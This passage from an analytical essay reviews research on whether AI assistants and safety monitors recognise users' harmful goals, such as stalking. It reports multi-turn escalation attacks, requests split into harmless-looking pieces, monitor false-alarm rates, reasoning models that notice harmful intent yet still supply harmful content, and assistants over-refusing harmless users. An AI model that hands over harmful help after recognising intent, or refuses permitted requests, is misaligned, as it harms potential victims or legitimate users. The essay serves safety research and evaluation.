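The probabilities a recogniser reports should also match how often it is right. Ganesh and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the voice-assistant messages. As the Qwen2.5 base models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, their accuracy rose from 23% to 69%, but the gap widened from 0.07 to 0.17. Instruction training narrowed the largest model's gap to 0.07, but across eight pairs of models it widened the gap more often than it narrowed it. A larger model may therefore choose the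 right goal more often but give less trustworthy probabilities, although a poor model can have a small gap just because its confidence is low.

For rare harms, lowering the false-positive rate matters most. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a flag from Chen's simplest prompt, with the false-positive rate capped at 10%, raises the probability of harm to about 0.09%. A larger model that caught every harmful conversation under the same cap would raise it only to 0.1%. One that caught the same share as before but flagged only 1% of benign conversations would raise it to about 0.9%. Comparisons of small and large monitors should therefore hold the catch rate fixed and measure how far the false-positive rate falls.

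## When a model suspects a harmful goal, does its answer change?

An assistant has to both infer the user's goal and act on that inference in its next reply, whereas a separate monitor only has to raise a flag and let someone else decide what happens next.

Recognizing a harmful goal and responding to it are separate abilities, and either can fail without the other. An assistant might suspect stalking and still answer in full, which is the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. Another might infer nothing about the user and refuse because the word "tracking" often appears in requests it learned to refuse. This assistant would block the stalker, but it would also turn away someone who is hiding from a violent former partner and wants to check their own bag for a tracker. The reply alone is therefore poor evidence of what a model inferred. Researchers can learn more by reading what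 the model writes before it answers.

### Suspicion in the reasoning

In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,128 harmful requests to 19 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o cut the reasoning into short passages and labelled them, matching human annotators' labels 89% of the time. One label marks passages where the model speculates about the user's intent, such as "The user might be trying to bypass content moderation". Others mark warnings that the request breaks a law or rule, passages that turn the request into a safe one, and passages that supply harmful content. On a typical safe path, the model speculates about intent, notes the broken rule and moves to a safe alternative. On an unsafe path, it may speculate about intent and go straight on to the harmful content.

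Their Intention Awareness score measures how often models do this. It counts a response if speculation about intent comes before any move to a safe alternative. Scores ranged from 29% for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model to 93% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows six of the models. A language model rated how dangerous each answer was and how easily somebody could carry it out, and the table gives both ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

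| Model | Intention Awareness | Answers without an explicit refusal | Danger of the answer | Ease of carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29% | 99% | 68 | 53 |
| EXAONE-7.8B | 36% | 98% | 59 | 55 |
| EXAONE-32B | 56% | 98% | 63 | 41 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 71% | 80% | 21 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 70% | 10 | 21 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93% | 30% | 3 | 17 |

Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between Intention Awareness and the danger of the answers was about −0.95, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. This doesn't show that suspicion makes answers safer, because the correlation compares different models, not one model's answers with and without suspicion. Developers who put more effort into safety training may have produced both more suspicious reasoning and safer answers. The two EXAONE models, which come from the same developer, don't follow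 the overall pattern. The larger one speculated about intent far more often, but its answers were slightly more dangerous.

Qwen3-8B's results show why counting refusals isn't enough. The model speculated about intent 90% of the time but explicitly refused only 30% of the requests. Its answers were still mostly harmless, so many of them must have avoided the harm in some other way.

Gao and colleagues also found that models often recognised the harmful intent in questions about cybersecurity and privacy, yet their answers were easier to carry out there than on any other subject. They conclude that helpfulness overrides this recognition. That may well be right, and it would matter for the stalking example, since their privacy category includes abuse of surveillance. But the rating ignores ethics, so a precise guide to securing a server could score as highly as a precise guide to breaking into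 one.

Every request was a single harmful message, so the test does not measure how often a model suspects innocent users or whether it can build up suspicion over several questions.

The experimenters could also switch off reasoning in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, the mid-sized models gave safer answers, while the smallest and largest gave riskier ones. Gao and colleagues report that the largest often treated a malicious request as if it had a legitimate premise. If so, that model erred in inferring the user's goal, not in acting on the inference. This is only one model, so its size may not be the cause.

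### Judging a text and writing it

In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) build on a finding they credit to Peng Ding and colleagues (2025), that models identify harmful content better when they evaluate a text than when they generate one. For example, a model might correctly label a guide to hiding a tracking tag as harmful, yet write one when a user asks.

Amram's result seems to point the other way, because the models' verdicts did not reflect information that their word probabilities contained. But Amram's models had to trace harmless-looking answers to a hidden intention, while the judges that Ma and colleagues describe look for harm in the text itself. Asking a model for a verdict probably helps more when the harm is visible.

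THRD puts such verdicts to work by surrounding an assistant with extra prompts, without retraining it. One prompt rates the latest request from 1 to 5. Another reads the whole conversation and decides whether it is heading towards harm, looking at how the subject has developed and whether the earlier messages form steps towards a harmful objective. A third examines the reply after the assistant has sent it and decides whether it may help somebody cause harm. The risk score for the current turn is

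score = R + (1 − (R − 1) / 4) · √(αH² + βE²)

R is the rating of the latest request, H is the verdict on the history, and E is the verdict on the assistant's reply. Both verdicts come from the previous turn. H and E each equal a fixed number γ if the verdict was bad and zero otherwise, and α and β set their weights. If the score has not fallen over three turns, the system adds a further penalty. The assistant answers normally up to a score of 2, answers under safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

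Suppose the question about the tracking tag is rated 2. With a clean history, the assistant answers it normally. If the system judged the conversation unsafe after the gym question, and the square root is 1 (an illustrative value), the score rises to 2.75 and the assistant answers cautiously. If the square root is 2.4, the score is 3.8 and the assistant refuses. The history matters most when the latest request looks innocent. It adds nothing for a request rated 5, because that request alone is enough reason to refuse.

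The verdicts on the history and the reply take effect one turn late. In the example, the assistant would already have answered the gym question by the time the third prompt examined that answer. Ma and colleagues accept this delay because one partly helpful reply seldom completes the harm, and checking every reply before sending it would take more computation.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, against two automated attacks that work towards a harmful answer over several turns. The attacks succeeded on 73% to 100% of the harmful objectives without a defence, and on 0.2% to 4.0% with THRD. They then removed parts of the system and repeated one of the tests on Llama.

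| Version of the system | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% |
| Rating of the latest request only | 33.3% |
| Without the verdict on the history | 26.1% |
| Without the verdict on the reply | 17.1% |
| Full system | 1.6% |

Rating the latest request produced the largest reduction, and the other two verdicts removed most of what was left. Judging the replies also helped, as expected if models judge better than they write. But Ma and colleagues did not compare a model's verdicts with its own writing on the same material, so the gain doesn't measure that difference.

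They also tested how much message order matters by shuffling the history before giving it to the model with the second prompt. Shuffling raised the success rate of one set of attacks from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. These differences are small, so the verdict seems to depend mostly on what the conversation contains and only slightly on how it escalates.

The effect on harmless users is less certain. THRD raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "kill the process", from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. Those requests are single messages, so they don't test how THRD judges the conversation history. They also don't test its harshest rule, which makes the assistant refuse everything in a conversation after one refusal. Removing this rule raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%, so the rule helps,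 but a single false alarm would make the assistant refuse the rest of an innocent conversation.

### Training a classifier to state the goal first

Another approach is to train a model to connect the goal with the judgement. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, did this with safety classifiers, which label a prompt safe or harmful before an assistant answers it. From an existing collection, they selected prompts that were hard for a set of classifiers to label, with an estimated probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Annotators read each prompt, wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve, and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers reduced to safe or harmful. Their dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

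Even people found it hard to judge whether a prompt was safe or harmful. When several annotators judged the same prompt, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Ferrao and colleagues compared four training methods:

- In supervised training, the model learns to write the human description of the intent and then the label.
- In preference training, it learns to favour the human annotation over a faulty one that a model produced. The fault is either an intent that leads to the wrong label or one that misdescribes the goal but leads to the right label.
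- In distillation, it learns from reasoning that a larger model wrote with the human intent and label in view.
- In reinforcement learning, it writes its own reasoning, intent and label, and earns a reward for the right label or for both the right label and a faithful intent.

The table gives the average F1 score for detecting harmful prompts on five outside benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Average F1 |
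|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None on AIMS | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference, against intents with the wrong label | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference, against unfaithful intents | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement, reward for the label | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement, reward for label and intent | 0.836 |
| Gemma-3-12B | None on AIMS | 0.802 |
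| Gemma-3-12B | Supervised | 0.808 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Distillation | 0.822 |
| GPT-5.4 | None on AIMS | 0.815 |

An eight-billion-parameter model thus beat GPT-5.4 after training on a little over a thousand prompts. It is harder to judge how much of this comes from learning about intent. The preference results are the weakest evidence. Ferrao and colleagues ran each version ten times with different faulty annotations, and the table shows the run that did best on validation data. The averages over ten runs were 0.795 and 0.786, against 0.792 for supervised training, so the typical gain was close to zero. The distillation results are more convincing. Training with intents beat training on reasoning alone in nine of twelve pairings of a larger and a smaller model, and in six of those nine the best result used human-written intents.

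Reinforcement learning gives the cleanest comparison, because both versions had to state an intent and only the reward differed. Rewarding a faithful intent raised the average score from 0.818 to 0.836. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks. One tests whether a classifier overreacts to harmless prompts with alarming words, and the other consists of real conversations with a chatbot. The score fell slightly on two others. A language model judged whether each intent was faithful. In a check on 100 cases, it agreed with an expert 74% of the time, compared with 80% for a second person.

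The errors that Ferrao and colleagues examined include both failures to infer the goal and failures to label the prompt correctly after inferring it. On one benchmark, 69% of the supervised model's mistakes were harmful prompts that it labelled safe, often because its description of the goal followed the user's cover story. In other cases the model described a harmless goal correctly but still labelled the prompt harmful. Reinforcement learning corrected 71 such false alarms on the chatbot conversations, and in six of them the two models had described the goal in largely the same words. Six is a small number, but a count based on shared words misses descriptions that mean the same thing in different words.

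These classifiers read single prompts and do not write replies. They show that a model can learn to base its verdict on the goal it infers, but they don't show whether an assistant would then change its answer late in a conversation.

### What developers measure

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to use earlier signs of distress or harmful intent when it answers a later request. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

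These internal tests on simulated high-risk conversations count how often the model gave the intended safe response. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so if the 50% is relative, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI interprets the gain as better recognition that earlier messages change the meaning of a later one, but a model that had simply become more careful about the whole subject would also score higher. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without its new notes on earlier conversations, but this comparison did not test the training.

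OpenAI does not explain why the gain was smaller for harm to others. One possibility is that people in distress often show it, while someone planning to hurt another person has a reason to hide the plan. Another is that the model already did better on those cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI reports significant gains on every set of these tests, but shows them only in charts, without figures in the text. In another test, automated attackers adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attempts. This standard is strict, since a model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would get through 100 of them only 37% of the time. Astra also did better than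 earlier models on this test, but both tests score the model's response, not whether it suspected a harmful goal.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in multi-turn tests, the model did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance, which includes stalking. The card's summary gives no rates for these changes. Both companies have since released newer models, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists, so the September results do not describe their latest systems.

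According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, that model responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. The summary links the improvement to updated grading that checks, among other things, whether the model refers the user to crisis services. A model can learn to make such referrals whenever the subject comes up, without inferring anything new about the person.

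In mid-2026, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but noted that it tended to raise concerns about the end goal of a request earlier in a conversation. A reply that names a possible goal shows what the model suspects, and when it comes early, the model may still have time to withhold the rest of what the user wants.

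## What happens when the guess is wrong, and can harm be limited without guessing?

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful conversations and flags 10% of harmless ones, roughly the performance of the better monitors in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones. The monitor flags 95 of those and 99,990 harmless ones, so about one flag in 1,050 is correct. At two minutes per flag, human reviewers would need about 3,300 hours to find the 95, or about 35 hours for each harmful conversation.

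For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.01%, or one harmless conversation in 10,500. A second monitor that rechecks every flagged conversation would help if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. With the same catch rate and false-positive rate, it would still flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so one flag in 112 would be right. However, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both monitors would probably react to the same alarming subjects.

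How much these mistakes matter depends on the response to a flag. If one flag in 1,050 is right, acting on flags is worthwhile only when the harm prevented is over 1,000 times as bad as treating one harmless user wrongly. A slightly more careful answer about tracking tags might pass that test because it affects most users very little, but closing the user's account seldom would.

### Flags on requests that the agent refused

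Pramod and colleagues also tested monitors on conversations where the agent refuses. They made three copies of each of 548 harmful conversations, identical to the original up to a chosen message, where the agent refuses instead of going ahead. In one copy, the agent refuses at the first harmful step, so it never does anything harmful. Monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of copies of this kind on most models, at thresholds that limited flags on ordinary benign conversations to 10%.

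Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because they define harm by what the agent does. The users in these conversations did have harmful goals, so a flag meant to identify such users would be correct. But a monitor that reacts to the subject of a conversation may also flag harmless users whom the assistant refused by mistake, such as someone who fears that a former partner has hidden a tracking tag in their bag. The assistant and the monitor would then tend to make mistakes about the same people.

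### When a harmless user explains

When an assistant misjudges a user, the user can try to explain. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested how well this works. They started with 398 questions that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose, such as a student on a marketing course asking how to impersonate a public figure on social media. A language model played the user, following a script that set whether each later message explained the purpose, pushed back, reworded the question or just acknowledged the reply. The resulting benchmark, CarryOnBench, has 5,970 conversations.

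For each question, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of harmless information that would serve the user's real purpose, and measured what share of them each model supplied. Another model rated the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counted as harmful. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Need met by first reply | Need met if purpose stated at the start | Need met after clarifying | Harmful first reply | Any harmful reply after clarifying |
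|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 46% | 50% | 8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 4% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 52% | 57% | 18% | 52% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 25% | 53% | 6% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 71% | 75% | 9% | 65% |

Across all 14 models, the first reply met between 10.5% and 37.6% of the user's need. Stating the purpose at the start raised this to between 25% and 72%, so the models had left out information they could supply. After clarification, 13 of the 14 models met more of the need than when the user stated the purpose at the start. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a conversation can work better than stating the purpose at once, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because a conversation gives the model several replies to meet the need and a single message gives it only one.

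Extra replies also give a model more chances to write something harmful. Conversations in which the user never explained the purpose help separate the effect of extra replies from the effect of explaining. In those conversations, the share of the user's need that was met rose by 5 to 20 points, compared with 24 to 51 points when the user explained, so explaining accounts for most of the gain in helpfulness. It accounts for a smaller share of the rise in harmfulness. GPT-5.4's average harmfulness rating rose by 1.3 points when users explained and by 0.7 when they didn't, which suggests that about half of the rise would have happened without an explanation.

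Pushing back without an explanation lowered the help in the next reply by about seven points relative to a model's average, and messages such as "I see, okay" lowered it by 16. Zheng and colleagues attribute the second drop to models growing more cautious when users disengage. A simpler explanation is that "I see, okay" contains no request, so the model has little to answer.

### Asking what a question is for

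The users in CarryOnBench explain their purpose without being asked, but the benchmark gives some idea of how much more helpful an assistant could be if it asked and got an honest answer. GPT-5.4 met about a third more of the user's total need once it knew the purpose. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, that could mean getting useful advice about checking a bag instead of a refusal.

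The risk comes from users who lie. Every user in the benchmark was honest, but if a model can't tell a true explanation from a false one, a false one would raise the chance of a harmful reply by roughly as much as the true ones did. Suppose one in 100 people who send such a question has a harmful purpose, and everyone gives a harmless explanation. With GPT-5.4, the 99 honest users would each get about 34 points more of what they need, while the dishonest user's chance of getting a harmful reply would rise by about 18 points. With Qwen3-Next-80B, the honest users would gain 45 points, but the dishonest user's chance would rise by 56. Either tradeoff might be acceptable if the worst outcome is a fake fan account, but not if the subject is weapons.

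An assistant can reduce the harm from a wrong guess by helping with the user's stated purpose instead of answering the original question. If the user says that they fear a hidden tag, the assistant can explain how to find one and where to get help, without explaining how well a tag can be concealed. An honest user gets what they need, and a stalker who tells the same story gets advice that mostly helps victims, so the assistant doesn't have to decide whether to believe the story. This only works when the stated purpose requires different information from the harmful one. It doesn't work for a process server, who needs the same information as a stalker.

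Zheng and colleagues grouped conversations by how much the first reply helped. Those that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as the others, so a first refusal is a poor predictor of how safe the whole conversation will be.

### How people react to a partial answer

If an assistant is going to misjudge some users, it matters how its replies feel to them. In an earlier study, *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people in the United States questions to put to a chatbot, each with a harmless or malicious motive to imagine. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or as someone who wants to adapt them to offend people. Participants rated the chatbot's prewritten replies on seven-point scales for measures such as helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again.

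The replies were full answers, partial compliance, offers of related information, refusals with a reason, and flat refusals. Partial compliance meant giving general information and leaving out specific details without saying so. Participants liked full answers best, whatever motive they were asked to imagine. Partial compliance came next, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. How well the reply matched participants' expectations explained the most variation in the ratings, and the assigned motive explained almost none.

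Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent, though they add that accurate detection still helps direct refusals at the right users. Their evidence supports the advice about wording, but it can't show that intent matters little for safety, because the study measured how people felt about a reply, not what they could do with it. If participants pretending to have harmful intent were satisfied with an answer, that doesn't justify giving it.

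Partial compliance, as they define it, also hides that the assistant is holding something back. A frightened user who gets a vague answer about tracking tags may think nothing more is known and stop looking. The assistant could avoid this by saying openly what its answer leaves out, though it may lose some of the goodwill that vagueness earned. The study also used single exchanges, and the researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in their roles.

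### Judging the answer instead of the user

Safe completion trains a model to limit what its answer contains, instead of only deciding whether to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI used it for GPT-5. They abandoned the older approach, refusal training, because it made the outcome depend on how harmful a request sounded. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. It fully answered the one phrased like an engineering problem and refused the one that began "Tell me how". OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, notes that the person asking could be preparing a holiday display, a school project or an explosive.

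The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that consult a written safety policy and then choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, the model writes its own replies, and two other models score each one between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is

r = h · s

A dangerous answer has a safety score *s* of 0, so its total score is 0 however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but has a low helpfulness score *h*. If a limited answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its total is 0.6, which is higher than either. Suggesting a safe alternative can also raise *h*, so the scoring favors doing more than refusing.

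Multiplying the scores makes safety a strong incentive, but not an absolute limit. A borderline answer with *s* = 0.7 and *h* = 1 earns 0.7, more than the limited answer in the example. The trained model's safety therefore depends on how severely the safety scorer marks down borderline content.

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe replies nine percentage points more often on dual-use prompts and ten points more often on malicious ones. Because the two models differ in many other ways, a second comparison between models that differed only in safety training is better evidence about safe-completion training. Human reviewers judged 90% of replies safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained reply more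 helpful in 30%. The main gain was in helpfulness, and safety was about the same. An automated grader rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal acts, although its failures tended to be less severe.

The reviewers and the grader judged each reply separately, so none of these figures shows what happens when a user collects several safe replies.

### The same task with three different purposes

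*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models adjust when only the purpose of a request changes. It uses 115 sets of prompts. Each set contains harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of one task, matched for subject, detail and difficulty, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. Without this matching, a model could score well by reacting to the more alarming words in malicious prompts. Language models wrote and filtered the prompts, and four people checked them.

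A reply's utility is its helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, or zero if it is unsafe. The average utility across 20 models was 0.42, and GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.56. These figures include malicious requests, where even an ideal reply can offer little help, and the average on ambiguous requests alone was 0.48. Privacy, the subject closest to the stalking example, was among the weakest areas for both safety across a whole set and utility on ambiguous requests.

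Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the replies to ambiguous requests by the kind of help they gave.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the original request | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

Outright refusals made up the remaining 2%. General answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, which is a problem for any method that treats vagueness as a safeguard. A general account can still reveal which weak points matter. The prompts could partly explain this pattern, since models may have given general answers mainly when the request was already dangerous. Even so, the low figure for safer versions of the task supports answering a frightened user's purpose instead of their literal question.

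The replies also varied with phrasing. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model five wordings of every ambiguous request. All five replies were safe in 53% of cases, all five were unsafe in 21%, and the rest were mixed. A user's wording can therefore decide how much help they get, which is the problem that safe completion was meant to fix. When a model gave an unsafe reply, the researchers showed it the prompt again and asked whether it should answer fully, give a limited answer or refuse. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it had failed to apply a limit it could recognise.

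The automatic safety grader was least reliable on the ambiguous prompts, where it differed from the average human rating by 0.78 on a four-point scale, while a single human rater differed by 0.56. Small differences between models therefore mean little. Each harmless or malicious prompt also includes its purpose, so the benchmark tests whether models respond properly to a stated goal, not whether they can infer an unstated one.

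### Is goal recognition needed at all?

The case against relying on intent is strongest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably deduce a user's true intent from a request. It proposes judging the request's technical content by five measures: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Under this scheme, an answer that only finds security holes in a piece of software contributes little to an attack, while one that also includes code to exploit them contributes much more.

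The last of the five measures, how often legitimate users make a request, brings back part of goal recognition. It is close to the probability of the request given a harmless goal, which is one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. Linder and colleagues say that a rare request may suggest malicious intent. They avoid judging the individual user, but they still need to know what harmless users normally ask.

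OpenAI's policy uses intent more directly. If a user clearly says they want to cause harm, the model should refuse even when the information would otherwise be allowed. Linder and colleagues would have the rater ignore such statements. OpenAI's rule seems better here because harmless users rarely claim a harmful purpose, so such a claim is strong evidence of harmful intent. A user's claim to have a harmless purpose is much weaker evidence.

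In the stalking example, judging answers works surprisingly well. An assistant could tell everyone how people-search sites work and what photos reveal, but decline to work out when a named person is at the gym. It could explain how to find a tracking tag, but not how to hide one. The stalker would get little from this, and the assistant would not have accused anyone. The process server would not get the person's gym schedule either, which seems a tolerable loss.

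It works because two of the four questions are troubling by themselves. But in the aggregation conversations that Mishra and colleagues generated, where a user gathers facts about a private person, each answer would pass any test that considered only that answer. Linder and colleagues concede that attacks split into small requests pose the same problem, so they call their framework "necessary but not sufficient" and recommend adding controls that examine requests together.

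A control could limit harm without inferring what a particular user wants by checking what someone with a harmful goal could do with all the answers so far. Like plan recognition, this requires a list of harmful goals and knowledge of the steps that lead to them, but it requires no base rate of harmful intent and no judgment about the user. The control would stop supplying facts about a private person once the collection became dangerous, whoever was asking. However, it would treat every user as the worst plausible one, so someone hiding from a violent partner would face the same limits as a stalker.

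How much goal recognition adds then depends on how much harmless users lose under those limits. When models replied safely to both the harmless and the ambiguous version of a task, Uppaal and colleagues found that utility was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous one. This suggests that harmless users often lose little when they get a safe answer, though the tasks on which models gave two safe answers may be the easy ones. The loss would be much larger for a security tester who has permission to attack a client's system and needs working code. Any code that met the tester's needs would also help an attacker, so somebody has to establish the user's purpose. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof of the client's permission, would be more reliable than a guess based on the user's questions.

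### Privacy

Inferring people's goals also means monitoring them. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". If people review every flag, nearly all the conversations they read will be harmless. Many of those conversations would also be sensitive, because monitors react to subjects such as violence, which victims also discuss.

A correct guess can cause harm too. If a system records that a user is probably hiding from a former partner, that note could endanger the user if the partner gets into the account. A wrong guess could leave a process server recorded as a likely stalker. Asking for the user's purpose creates the same kind of record, in the user's own words.

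The objection applies less to inference, since an assistant has to read the conversation anyway to answer it. Most of the danger comes from storing the guess, sharing it with other people or combining it with guesses from other conversations. A system could avoid much of this by using its guess only to shape the next reply and deleting it when the conversation ends. Judging the answers so far instead of the user would also produce a less sensitive record, although the system would still have to keep the conversation while it lasts. Neither approach would let a company investigate a dangerous user afterwards, so a company that wants to do that has to accept more surveillance.
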